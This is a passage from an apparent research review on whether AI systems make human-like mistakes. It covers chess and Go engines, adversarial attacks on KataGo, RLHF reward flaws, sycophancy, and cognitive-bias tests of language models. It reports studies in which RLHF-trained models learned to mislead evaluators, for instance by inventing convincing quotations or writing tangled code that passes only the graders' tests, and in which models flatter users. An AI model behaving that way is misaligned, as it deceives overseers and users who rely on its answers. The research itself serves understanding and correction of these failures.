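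*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Averaged over three skill groups, it matched 53.25% of human moves, against 51.39% for the best of the original networks, and it gave higher probabilities to the blunders people actually made. The bigger gain was in consistency. The separate networks might predict that players would handle a position correctly at one rating, go wrong at the next and recover at the one after. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2, but in only 1% for the original Maia. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced the newest version, Maia-3. *Amadeus* (2026) reports that it matches 57.1% of moves, though this was measured on different games.

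Maia-2 is also relevant to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Kulveit over whether a system that predicts errors must be prone to making them. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that one can change the rating given to Maia-2 while keeping the position and the network's weights fixed. Tang and colleagues found that in about 22% of positions, it predicts an inferior move at lower ratings and the best move from some rating upwards. The network can find the best move in those positions, so the mistakes it predicts for weaker players don't come from a limit on its own ability.

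Tang and colleagues also tried to read Stockfish's assessment of a position from Maia-2's internal activity. This worked better before the network had taken the players' ratings into account, perhaps because the later layers adjust for human imperfection. All this favours Yudkowsky's view that a model can predict human mistakes without being prone to them, but it doesn't rule out Kulveit's suggestion that the network produces the mistakes by running something like a weak player's reasoning.

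### Known human habits in Maia's play

Chess writers have described kinds of good moves that people tend to overlook. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) tested whether Maia shares these tendencies, using 10,000 positions in which Maia 1900 and a Leela network preferred different moves. Maia chose captures and checks more often than Leela, which fits a human preference for aggressive moves. It also castled more often and moved its knights, bishops and queen more readily, as chess clubs teach, and it made fewer moves on the edges of the board. People are also said to overlook retreats, but Maia retreated no less often than Leela.

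This is clearer evidence of a human style than of human mistakes. The researchers counted kinds of moves rather than errors, and a preference for captures is a bias only if it makes a player miss better moves. Some of the differences could also come from peculiarities of Leela.

Another experiment in the same work gives better evidence that the two kinds of training lead to different weaknesses. Maia and a Leela network of similar strength played as a team against Stockfish, with a manager choosing between their moves whenever they disagreed. With draws counted as half a win, Maia scored 40% on its own and Leela 35%. With a manager that could simulate how the game would continue, the team scored 80%. Such a manager would gain something from any two players who disagree, so the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. But each network must often have had a better move where the other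 went wrong.

### AlphaGo Zero against its human-trained twin

Silver and colleagues trained two Go networks of the same design, one on amateur games and the other by self-play. They then tested how often each network's first choice matched the move a professional had played. The human-trained network matched 54.3% of professional moves and the self-play network 49.0%. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

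Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero's strategy might be qualitatively different from human play. But a network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move about half the time, and a larger one that trained for 40 days did so 51.3% of the time. Much of the resemblance must therefore come from the game itself. If a position has only one good move, strong players tend to find it however they learned. The 5-point gap between the human-trained network and the smaller self-play network is a better guide to the influence of human data than the 54.3%, but it is also imperfect, because the self-play network was the stronger player.

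AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard human corner sequences, and later favored previously unknown variations. But it learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, almost at once, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. This is a single example, but it suggests that what is easy for people need not be easy for a program that learns without human games.

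### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo, an open-source Go program, also learns by self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an *adversary*, a program designed only to beat KataGo. The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to see how it would play in any position. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a superhuman setting. When KataGo used 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

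The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo badly underestimates the danger to such rings. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. People can easily avoid this mistake. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. Other players have since used the same strategy against several other leading programs.

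KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions with these rings. The original adversary then almost never won, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 search steps. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persisted after much more of this defensive training. A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps. Another adversary beat a slightly earlier version by getting it to give away two stones for no reason, although this worked less well when KataGo searched more.

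Tseng and colleagues tried two other defences. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 steps. In the other, they used a transformer, the type of network used in language models, instead of KataGo's type, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suspected that the older design caused the weakness, but the new program lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

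That left self-play as a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may seldom encounter the positions it misjudges. Tseng and colleagues did not prove this, and the weakness may come from deep learning more generally.

In either case, a program that learned from no human games can have a weakness that no competent person shares. So when a language model fails in a way that seems alien, the human text or the raters may not be the cause, and more human data may not help. None of these experiments tested whether human games would have prevented the ring problem, but training on examples of the problem did not eliminate it, and ordinary human games probably contain few such rings.

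Comparing KataGo with people is somewhat unfair, because the adversary trained on a huge number of games against a fixed version of KataGo that could not learn from its losses. Nobody can search for a person's weaknesses this way, and people may have blind spots that only such a search would find. But this does not fully explain KataGo's failure, since amateurs can learn to avoid the trap and KataGo could not do so reliably even after extensive training.

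### From games to language

In Go, both players see the whole board, and the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so self-play gets a reliable reward from every game. Training a language model on verifiable rewards is similar, but essays and advice have no final score. So the success of self-play in Go without human data is a better guide to what verifiable rewards might do than to the rest of a language model's training.

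Search complicates the comparison further, because much of AlphaGo Zero's superiority over people came from search and not directly from what its network had learned. The final network was rated 3,055 when it played without looking ahead and 5,185 with search. Search can help networks trained on human games too. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that learned only from human games. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at a level of 2136 without search and 2528 with it. Search also helped Allie predict the moves of players rated above 2300, whereas it had made Maia's predictions worse. Strong players look further ahead, so imitating them may require some search.

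Allie's tests also included GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI did not build to play chess. GPT-3.5 predicted 53.7% of human moves from the written record of a game, compared with 55.7% for Allie and 51.6% for the Maia networks on the same test. So a model trained on general text can imitate chess players about as well as a program designed to do so.

AlphaGo Master is the closest equivalent in Go to the mixed training of current language models. It began with human games and then improved through the same kind of self-play as AlphaGo Zero. It beat leading professionals 60–0, so starting from human games did not limit it to human-level play. It then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but the human games may not be the reason, because AlphaGo Master also used features that people had designed by hand.

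## What training on human judgment passes on

Essays and advice have no final score, so developers train models on people's opinions of the writing. In RLHF, people's ability to judge work therefore matters more than their ability to do it, and the two abilities can differ greatly.

Judging work is often easier than doing it. Most people can check a completed sudoku in a few minutes, and people who could never write a good joke can tell which of two jokes is funnier. On tasks like these, ratings could train a model to perform much better than its raters. But a programmer who writes sound code may still miss a bug in someone else's, especially with only ten minutes to look. When raters miss an error, they score a wrong answer that looks right as highly as a correct one.

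*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward: whether the answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and the score from an automatic stand-in for that person, usually a reward model. Training uses the stand-in's score, so errors can enter both when people rate answers and when the reward model learns from their ratings.

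### The truth or the rater's verdict

In a 2021 report, Paul Christiano and two co-authors asked how to get a model to report the information it has when people can't check the answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two outcomes the report contrasts. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents about the world, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence the judge has. The two give the same answer wherever the judge is right, so their ratings can differ only where the judge is wrong, and there the simulator is rated higher.

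Even so, a model won't necessarily become a simulator. Suppose a rater marks 1,000 answers as true or false and gets 50 of them wrong. If the errors are random, a model that tracks the truth matches 950 of the verdicts and can do better only by memorising individual cases. But if the errors are exactly the false answers that agreed with the user's opinion, the rule "true, or agrees with the user" matches all 1,000 verdicts and is hardly more complicated than "true" alone.

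Harris and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so a model that has picked up a good sense of the truth in pretraining may treat scattered errors in the ratings as noise. Systematic errors are simple patterns, so the model tends to learn them. On this view, whether raters' mistakes follow a rule matters more than how many they make. The argument assumes that a model can hold information it doesn't report. Other researchers have found some evidence for this by predicting from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, even when the model's text was misleading.

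A perfect human simulator would share its raters' misjudgments, so it would seem very human on questions that mislead them. It could still far outperform them at any task where they can recognise a good answer but can't produce one.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Wen and colleagues tested what ordinary RLHF does when raters can't easily check the answers. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a competition programming problem. The researchers compared two small open models, each with 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF.

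They trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other from users' general preferences on the comparison website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had typically checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

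They then asked people to judge 250 outputs from each model without knowing which model produced them. The 35 readers had three minutes per question. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
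| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. Neither group was trying less hard, since the readers used the full three minutes for both models and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

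The evaluators' comments help to explain the change. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more convincing quotations and statistics to support it. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. For one problem, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test its evaluator tried. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set, but it passed every test its evaluator tried.

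As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for correctness. The models did become more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less. Overall approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because this reward ignored the quality of the reading model's explanations, which often left people unsure. So most of the effect came from the gap between the original reward and correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

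The size of the effect depends on the conditions. Nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so this tested judgment under time pressure, although public comparison sites often collect ratings just as hastily. The reading results are better evidence about human ratings than the programming results, because the programming reward only simulated human ratings. The simulation was fairly good, though, since its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators.

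The mistakes that remained after this training were ones people overlook, but people wouldn't necessarily make them. For example, a student who misses a bug in tangled code wouldn't necessarily have written such code. Human ratings can therefore clearly affect which errors a model makes without making those errors resemble human ones.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The evaluators in that experiment were at least roughly a match for the models. To study what happens when the supervisor is much less capable than the model, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human. The team, at OpenAI, first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model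 on correct answers to see how well it could do. They summarised the result as the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small supervisor's accuracy, "weak-to-strong" is the large model's accuracy after learning from the supervisor, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct answers instead. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or one half. The PGR would be 0 if the large model copied its supervisor perfectly and 1 if it ignored all the supervisor's mistakes.

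On 22 language tasks, including questions about ethics, common sense and the tone of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. In chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Results were worst in reward modelling, where students had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people had preferred and usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

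The "correct answers" in the reward-modelling task are themselves human preferences, so the 10% figure measures how well a large model works out what people prefer from a small model's rough version of those preferences. It doesn't measure how well a model corrects for human error. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that a model will infer what raters meant from imperfect ratings.

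The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have agreed on some wrong answers. They copied more mistakes as training continued. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for keeping its own confident predictions when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. The large model was therefore already capable of much of the missing performance, but training on the labels alone had not produced it.

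Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, whose errors may be easier to copy. Pretraining gives every language model a great deal of practice at predicting people, whereas these students had no particular practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. The results could also be too optimistic because the students had probably encountered many of these tasks in human text, which would make the right answers easier to bring out than abilities that no person has.

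A later paper, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), applies the same three-model design to reward models and examines what happens when the preferences in the test differ from those in training. Its title indicates that a gain on familiar preferences doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar ones.

### Single verdicts and whole categories

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, investigated which copied errors spread to new questions, using 814 reinforcement learning runs. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Other language models acted as judges. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct and accepted those above a threshold. An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer earned nothing, and "I don't know" earned half a point.

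The threshold had to be strict because at the default setting of 50%, one judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models it trained learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance raised the threshold, in the strictest case to 98%, where the judge accepted only 35% of the answers. At that setting, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave the answer a 96% chance of being correct.

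Before training, Llama correctly named the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 tries. After training, it answered that it didn't know. It gave the same response for 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it had named correctly before, including those of Yugoslavia and South Vietnam, but it still answered questions about present-day states. None of these test questions had appeared in training. The 750 training questions included only 12 about former states that Llama answered correctly, and the judge had rejected 11 of those answers.

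To test whether these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's decisions and changed only the twelve. They used a more lenient threshold, at which the judge accepted as many answers as an answer key would. Llama later refused questions about 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when they had accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when they had rejected all twelve. In a similar experiment at the strict threshold, rejecting four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

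When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused, so it still had most of the information. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance fits this case well. An ordinary test would record a large gap in the model's knowledge of history, although the change was in its tendency to answer. People don't usually have this kind of gap, since someone who knows that Rome was the capital of the Roman Empire doesn't usually claim ignorance when asked.

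Verdicts on individual answers hardly affect a model's answers to other questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary rule with no learnable pattern. The model they trained with it memorised the accepted errors one by one. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only about 35% of its wrong answers to new ones, the rate expected by chance.

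Correct verdicts didn't carry over to new questions much better. Training with a full answer key, or with the far stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions than training without such knowledge. A reward can only select among answers that the model already gives, and no grader is present when the model meets a new question. The model can only carry over rules that it can apply by looking at the question or at the form of its own answer. For example, training with a grader that favoured long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

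The trained models also made sharper distinctions than their judges. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained on its judgments refused 89% and 5%, respectively. Replacing the single judge with a majority vote of five made no real difference, because the judges mostly doubted the same answers and voting removes only errors that aren't shared. The same is true when models imitate text.

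People played only a small part in this study, labelling 200 answers to check the researchers' record of which were right. They agreed with it in 93% of the cases they could settle. The study therefore doesn't show that human raters doubt whole categories of correct answers, but it suggests what would happen if they did, because the effect doesn't seem to depend on who rejects the answers. Verdicts set by hand produced the effect without any judge. An answer key that wrongly rejected more than a third of correct answers did similar damage, but its errors fell on all kinds of question, so Llama learned to refuse 70% of all questions. Human raters probably share some doubts of this sort, for instance about answers that sound odd to non-specialists, but nobody has shown this in a comparable experiment.

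The results may also be specific to the task. All the questions had answers a few words long, and a penalty kept the models close to their original behaviour. One attempt to find the same effect in how models refuse requests was inconclusive, because the judges' rejections there weren't concentrated in particular categories.

### Where the learned judge departs from its raters

In ordinary RLHF, raters' judgments are used to train a reward model, whose scores are then used to train the language model. Those scores can favor features that the raters don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this for five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Then they had three people and four reward models, all trained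 on the same preference data, judge each of 100 pairs per feature.

The reward models chose differently from the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of that is noise, because three people are a small panel and any individual rater would sometimes disagree with the majority too. But the five features also correlated in opposite directions with the two sets of choices, slightly negatively with people's (−0.12 on average) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36 on average).

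The disagreement was greatest for jargon and vagueness, occurring in more than half of the pairs. It was only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too.

Reward models may learn to favour jargon from human choices, even if people don't favour the jargon itself. In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen it because it was more expert or more complete. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon to an answer and changed little else, people no longer favoured it, but the reward models did. The training data gave the reward models no easy way to separate jargon from the qualities that came with it. This explanation fits the correlations, but the researchers didn't test it by training new reward models on data without the pattern.

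Attempts to remove a preference for long answers can create the opposite preference. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Some right answers were concise, at about 170 words, and others were padded to nearly 480. An older model picked the right answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose makers had selected the training data to discourage a preference for length, picked the right answer less often when it was padded. They sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one, a bias that did not come from the raters.

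All five reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was stated with doubt. A language model trained on these scores would learn to sound confident whether or not it was right. The study had no human comparison group, so we can't tell whether this preference came from the raters.

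The scores also depended slightly on how closely an answer resembled the typical writing of particular language models, a quirk that is harder to imagine in a person. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of those models.

### How flattery grows

The best-known side effect of training on approval is *sycophancy*, or agreeing with users when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues traced this partly to the ratings, because people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

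Bharadwaj and colleagues found a weaker human preference for flattery. People chose the more flattering reply only about half the time. But the study's rewritten replies were blatant, praising the user's "insightful question", and people may object to that more than to quiet agreement. Language models acting as judges, which developers increasingly use in place of human raters, chose the flattering reply about 75–85% of the time. In this case, replacing people with models makes a human weakness much worse.

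The reward models chose the flattering reply about as often as people did, but often on different pairs. They disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. If two judges each choose the flattering reply half the time and their choices are unrelated, they will disagree on 50%. Knowing which flattering replies people preferred would therefore help only a little in predicting which ones the reward models preferred.

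Fein and colleagues tested a more serious kind of agreement. They kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The answer that agreed with the user now scored highest in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the reward model. Ignorance can't explain this result, because the reward models had scored the right answer highest without the suggestion.

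Even a mild preference in the ratings can produce a strong one in the trained model, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically. RLHF usually maximises reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this changes the probability π of each reply y to a prompt x as follows:

π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x) · e^(β·r(x,y)) / Z

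Here r is the reward, β is how hard the training pushes, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If p is the earlier probability of agreeing with a user's false belief, that probability changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over replies that agree and m₀ is its average over replies that don't. Flattery increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the model almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with, so a model that is sure of a fact is fairly safe from this effect.

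RLHF can make a model favor agreement more than its raters do, as a simple calculation shows. Reward models are commonly trained on the assumption that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If raters choose a reply that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 60% of the time, the rewards differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose the model agreed with the belief 30% of the time before RLHF, and that all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies another. After RLHF, it would agree 39% of the time with β = 1 and 76% of the time with β = 5, compared with the raters' 60%.

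Shapira and colleagues point out that because real rewards vary from reply to reply, a few flattering replies with very high scores can dominate m₁ when β is large, even if corrections score higher on average. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and optimising for them changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

### Correcting for the raters

Some attempts to fix these problems change the reward model but not the ratings. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For flattery, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. They had already chosen flattering replies slightly less often than people did, so the extra training pushed them further from the human rate.

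Fein and colleagues found and removed a direction in the reward model's internal activity that distinguished, for example, hesitant answers from plain ones. This reduced the biases about length, doubt and answer position without much loss of overall accuracy. It didn't work for flattery. Making a reward model agree less with users who were wrong also made it agree less with users who were right, or caused other problems. This may be because agreeing with the user is often correct, and the reward model has no separate signal for when it isn't.

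Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep RLHF from increasing flattery. This would not remove any flattery the model had before RLHF.

Other methods change how much the training trusts each rating. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model estimate the probability D that a rater's choice reflected a cognitive bias, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. They then gave the rating a weight of

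w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

so that suspicious choices counted for little. The constant θ sets the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, three out of four ratings favoured the biased answer. The original model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After standard RLHF on these ratings that fell to about 2%, but with the weights it rose to 67.6%.

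These ratings were simulated, and the questions came from a collection designed to display known biases, which probably makes the biases easier to spot than they would be in everyday ratings. The method also depended heavily on the model that identified the biases. Compared with standard RLHF, the weights improved the results by over 80 points for the 21 biases the model identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it could hardly identify. A bias that nobody has described yet would presumably be just as hard to identify. How much any correction to the ratings can achieve also depends on whether language models acquire such biases mainly from raters or already from pretraining.

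Harris and colleagues keep the faulty feedback but tell the model about it. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and the reward partly favoured agreement. Each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The test prompt described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, which no training prompt had done. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. However, the method failed in three of nine runs, and the task was very simple.

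Their second experiment used politically slanted articles. The original model gave even-handed responses 82.0% of the time. Training on the articles lowered that share to 49.8%, and truthful descriptions of the slant raised it to 64.8%, which reversed less than half of the drop.

Yue and Vance found that a narrower task, teaching a model when to say "I don't know", may not require a judge. They asked the untrained model each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On new questions, this worked about as well on average as training with the real answers. When asked for the capitals of former states, the models refused only about a tenth of the questions they knew the answers to. The exception was a model that was badly overconfident on one set of questions, where the required agreement had to rise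 from 20 to 27. Finding the right number takes a sample of questions with known answers.

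## Tests for human cognitive biases

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure from a standard of good reasoning. Psychologists have studied such biases in people for more than fifty years, and they know the direction of the error for most of them. Biases are therefore a convenient way to test whether models make the same mistakes as people. They are less useful for testing whether models perform at the same level as people or find the same questions hard.

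### How to measure a bias

The usual method is to compare a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in the element expected to cause the bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025) provides 30,000 such tests covering 30 biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes one of its tests of *anchoring*, the pull of a number someone has just mentioned. The model plays a quality assurance manager who must assign some of the company's testing equipment to a new protocol. The control prompt asks what share to allocate. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%, then asks the same question as the control. Both prompts offer the same eleven answers, from 0% to 100%.

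Suppose a model chooses 45% on average without the anchor and 60% with it. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores such pairs as

s = k · (treatment − control) / (length of the scale)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people shift. Here s is 15/100, or 0.15. A score of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and a score of −0.15 would mean that the model moved just as far away from the anchor. Malberg and colleagues divide by the larger of the two answers instead of the length of the scale. The same answers then score 15/60, or 0.25, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

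Moving towards the anchor isn't necessarily a mistake. A manager who hears someone ask about "more than 74%" might reasonably take it as a hint about what is normal. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tells the model that the number came either from a random generator or from a reliable source, since only a shift towards the random number is clearly a bias.

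### From GPT-3 to the chatbots

Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 classic psychology problems and, according to Kraishan, found several human-like errors, including the *conjunction fallacy*. People who read that Linda cared deeply about social justice as a student often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

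Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2022 that language models, like people, were influenced by whether a conclusion was believable when judging whether it followed logically. Many people accept this argument because its conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow: "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." Later work by the same team found this effect in two kinds of logic problem, according to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025). *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) reported many human biases in Google's PaLM 2 models and found that the larger models were somewhat more prone to some fallacies.

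Hagendorff and colleagues, by contrast, found that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. But Malberg and colleagues found cognitive biases across 20 models. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight biases and, according to Kraishan's summary, found behaviour consistent with them in 18% to 57% of cases.

Some of this disagreement may come from mixing biases in beliefs with biases in preferences. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 and separated questions about beliefs, which have a right answer, from questions about preferences. In one preference problem, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. Most people take the certain $500. In a second problem, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing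 $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people then gamble, although the final amounts are the same in both problems.

Stronger models were more rational on belief questions but more like people on preference questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, compared with two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, and Claude 2 to one. Bini and colleagues suspect that RLHF made the preferences more human, but they did not test this.

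The belief questions are better evidence here, because a human-like preference may not be a mistake. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more broadly that people's mental shortcuts work in many situations, so removing one from a model doesn't always improve its decisions.

### Biases that have shrunk

In late 2026, Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models. One set of problems concerned *base rates*, meaning how common something is overall. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, the test correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 990, so someone with a positive result has only an 8.3% chance of being ill. People tend to neglect the 1% and guess far too high. Every model did so well on these problems in preliminary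 trials that Jhang dropped the planned tests of base-rate neglect.

These problems gave all the numbers plainly. When Jhang told similar problems as stories, GPT-4o mini's answers were off by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3 8B's by 30. This was a pilot with four problems per condition and two weak models, so it is weak evidence about the strongest ones. But it suggests that models did well on the plain versions partly because of how those versions laid out the calculation.

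Conjunction errors have become rare too. Jhang wrote new character sketches, including one of Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking and records every bird he sees. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. On average, Sonnet 5.5 and the high-reasoning setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated such combinations as less likely than the single statement, as they should. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models rated the combinations 2 to 3 points higher, relative to the single statement, when they judged the two in separate conversations. This could be a trace of the human bias, or the models may apply the rule more carefully when they see both statements together.

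Jhang also cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues that compared GPT-5 directly with people. GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgments, while people broke it in 58.5% of theirs.

Beliefs interfere less with logic in many newer models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares accuracy on arguments where logic and common sense agree with accuracy on those where they conflict. The gap was 47 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. A reasoning version of Qwen3 with 80 billion parameters still had a gap of 28 points, so greater capability alone didn't remove the gap. The models with the smallest gaps were right more than 98% of the time on both kinds of argument, which leaves hardly any room for a bias to appear.

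### Biases that persist or reverse

Kraishan took 30 pairs of prompts, five for each of six biases, from the collection of Malberg and colleagues. He tested seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most were about a year older than the models Jhang tested. Each model answered every prompt ten times.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Mean score | 95% interval |
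|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move towards a number they have just seen | +0.16 | +0.11 to +0.22 |
| Availability | Think events likelier if examples come easily to mind | −0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |
| Escalation | Continue a failing project because of what they have put in | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
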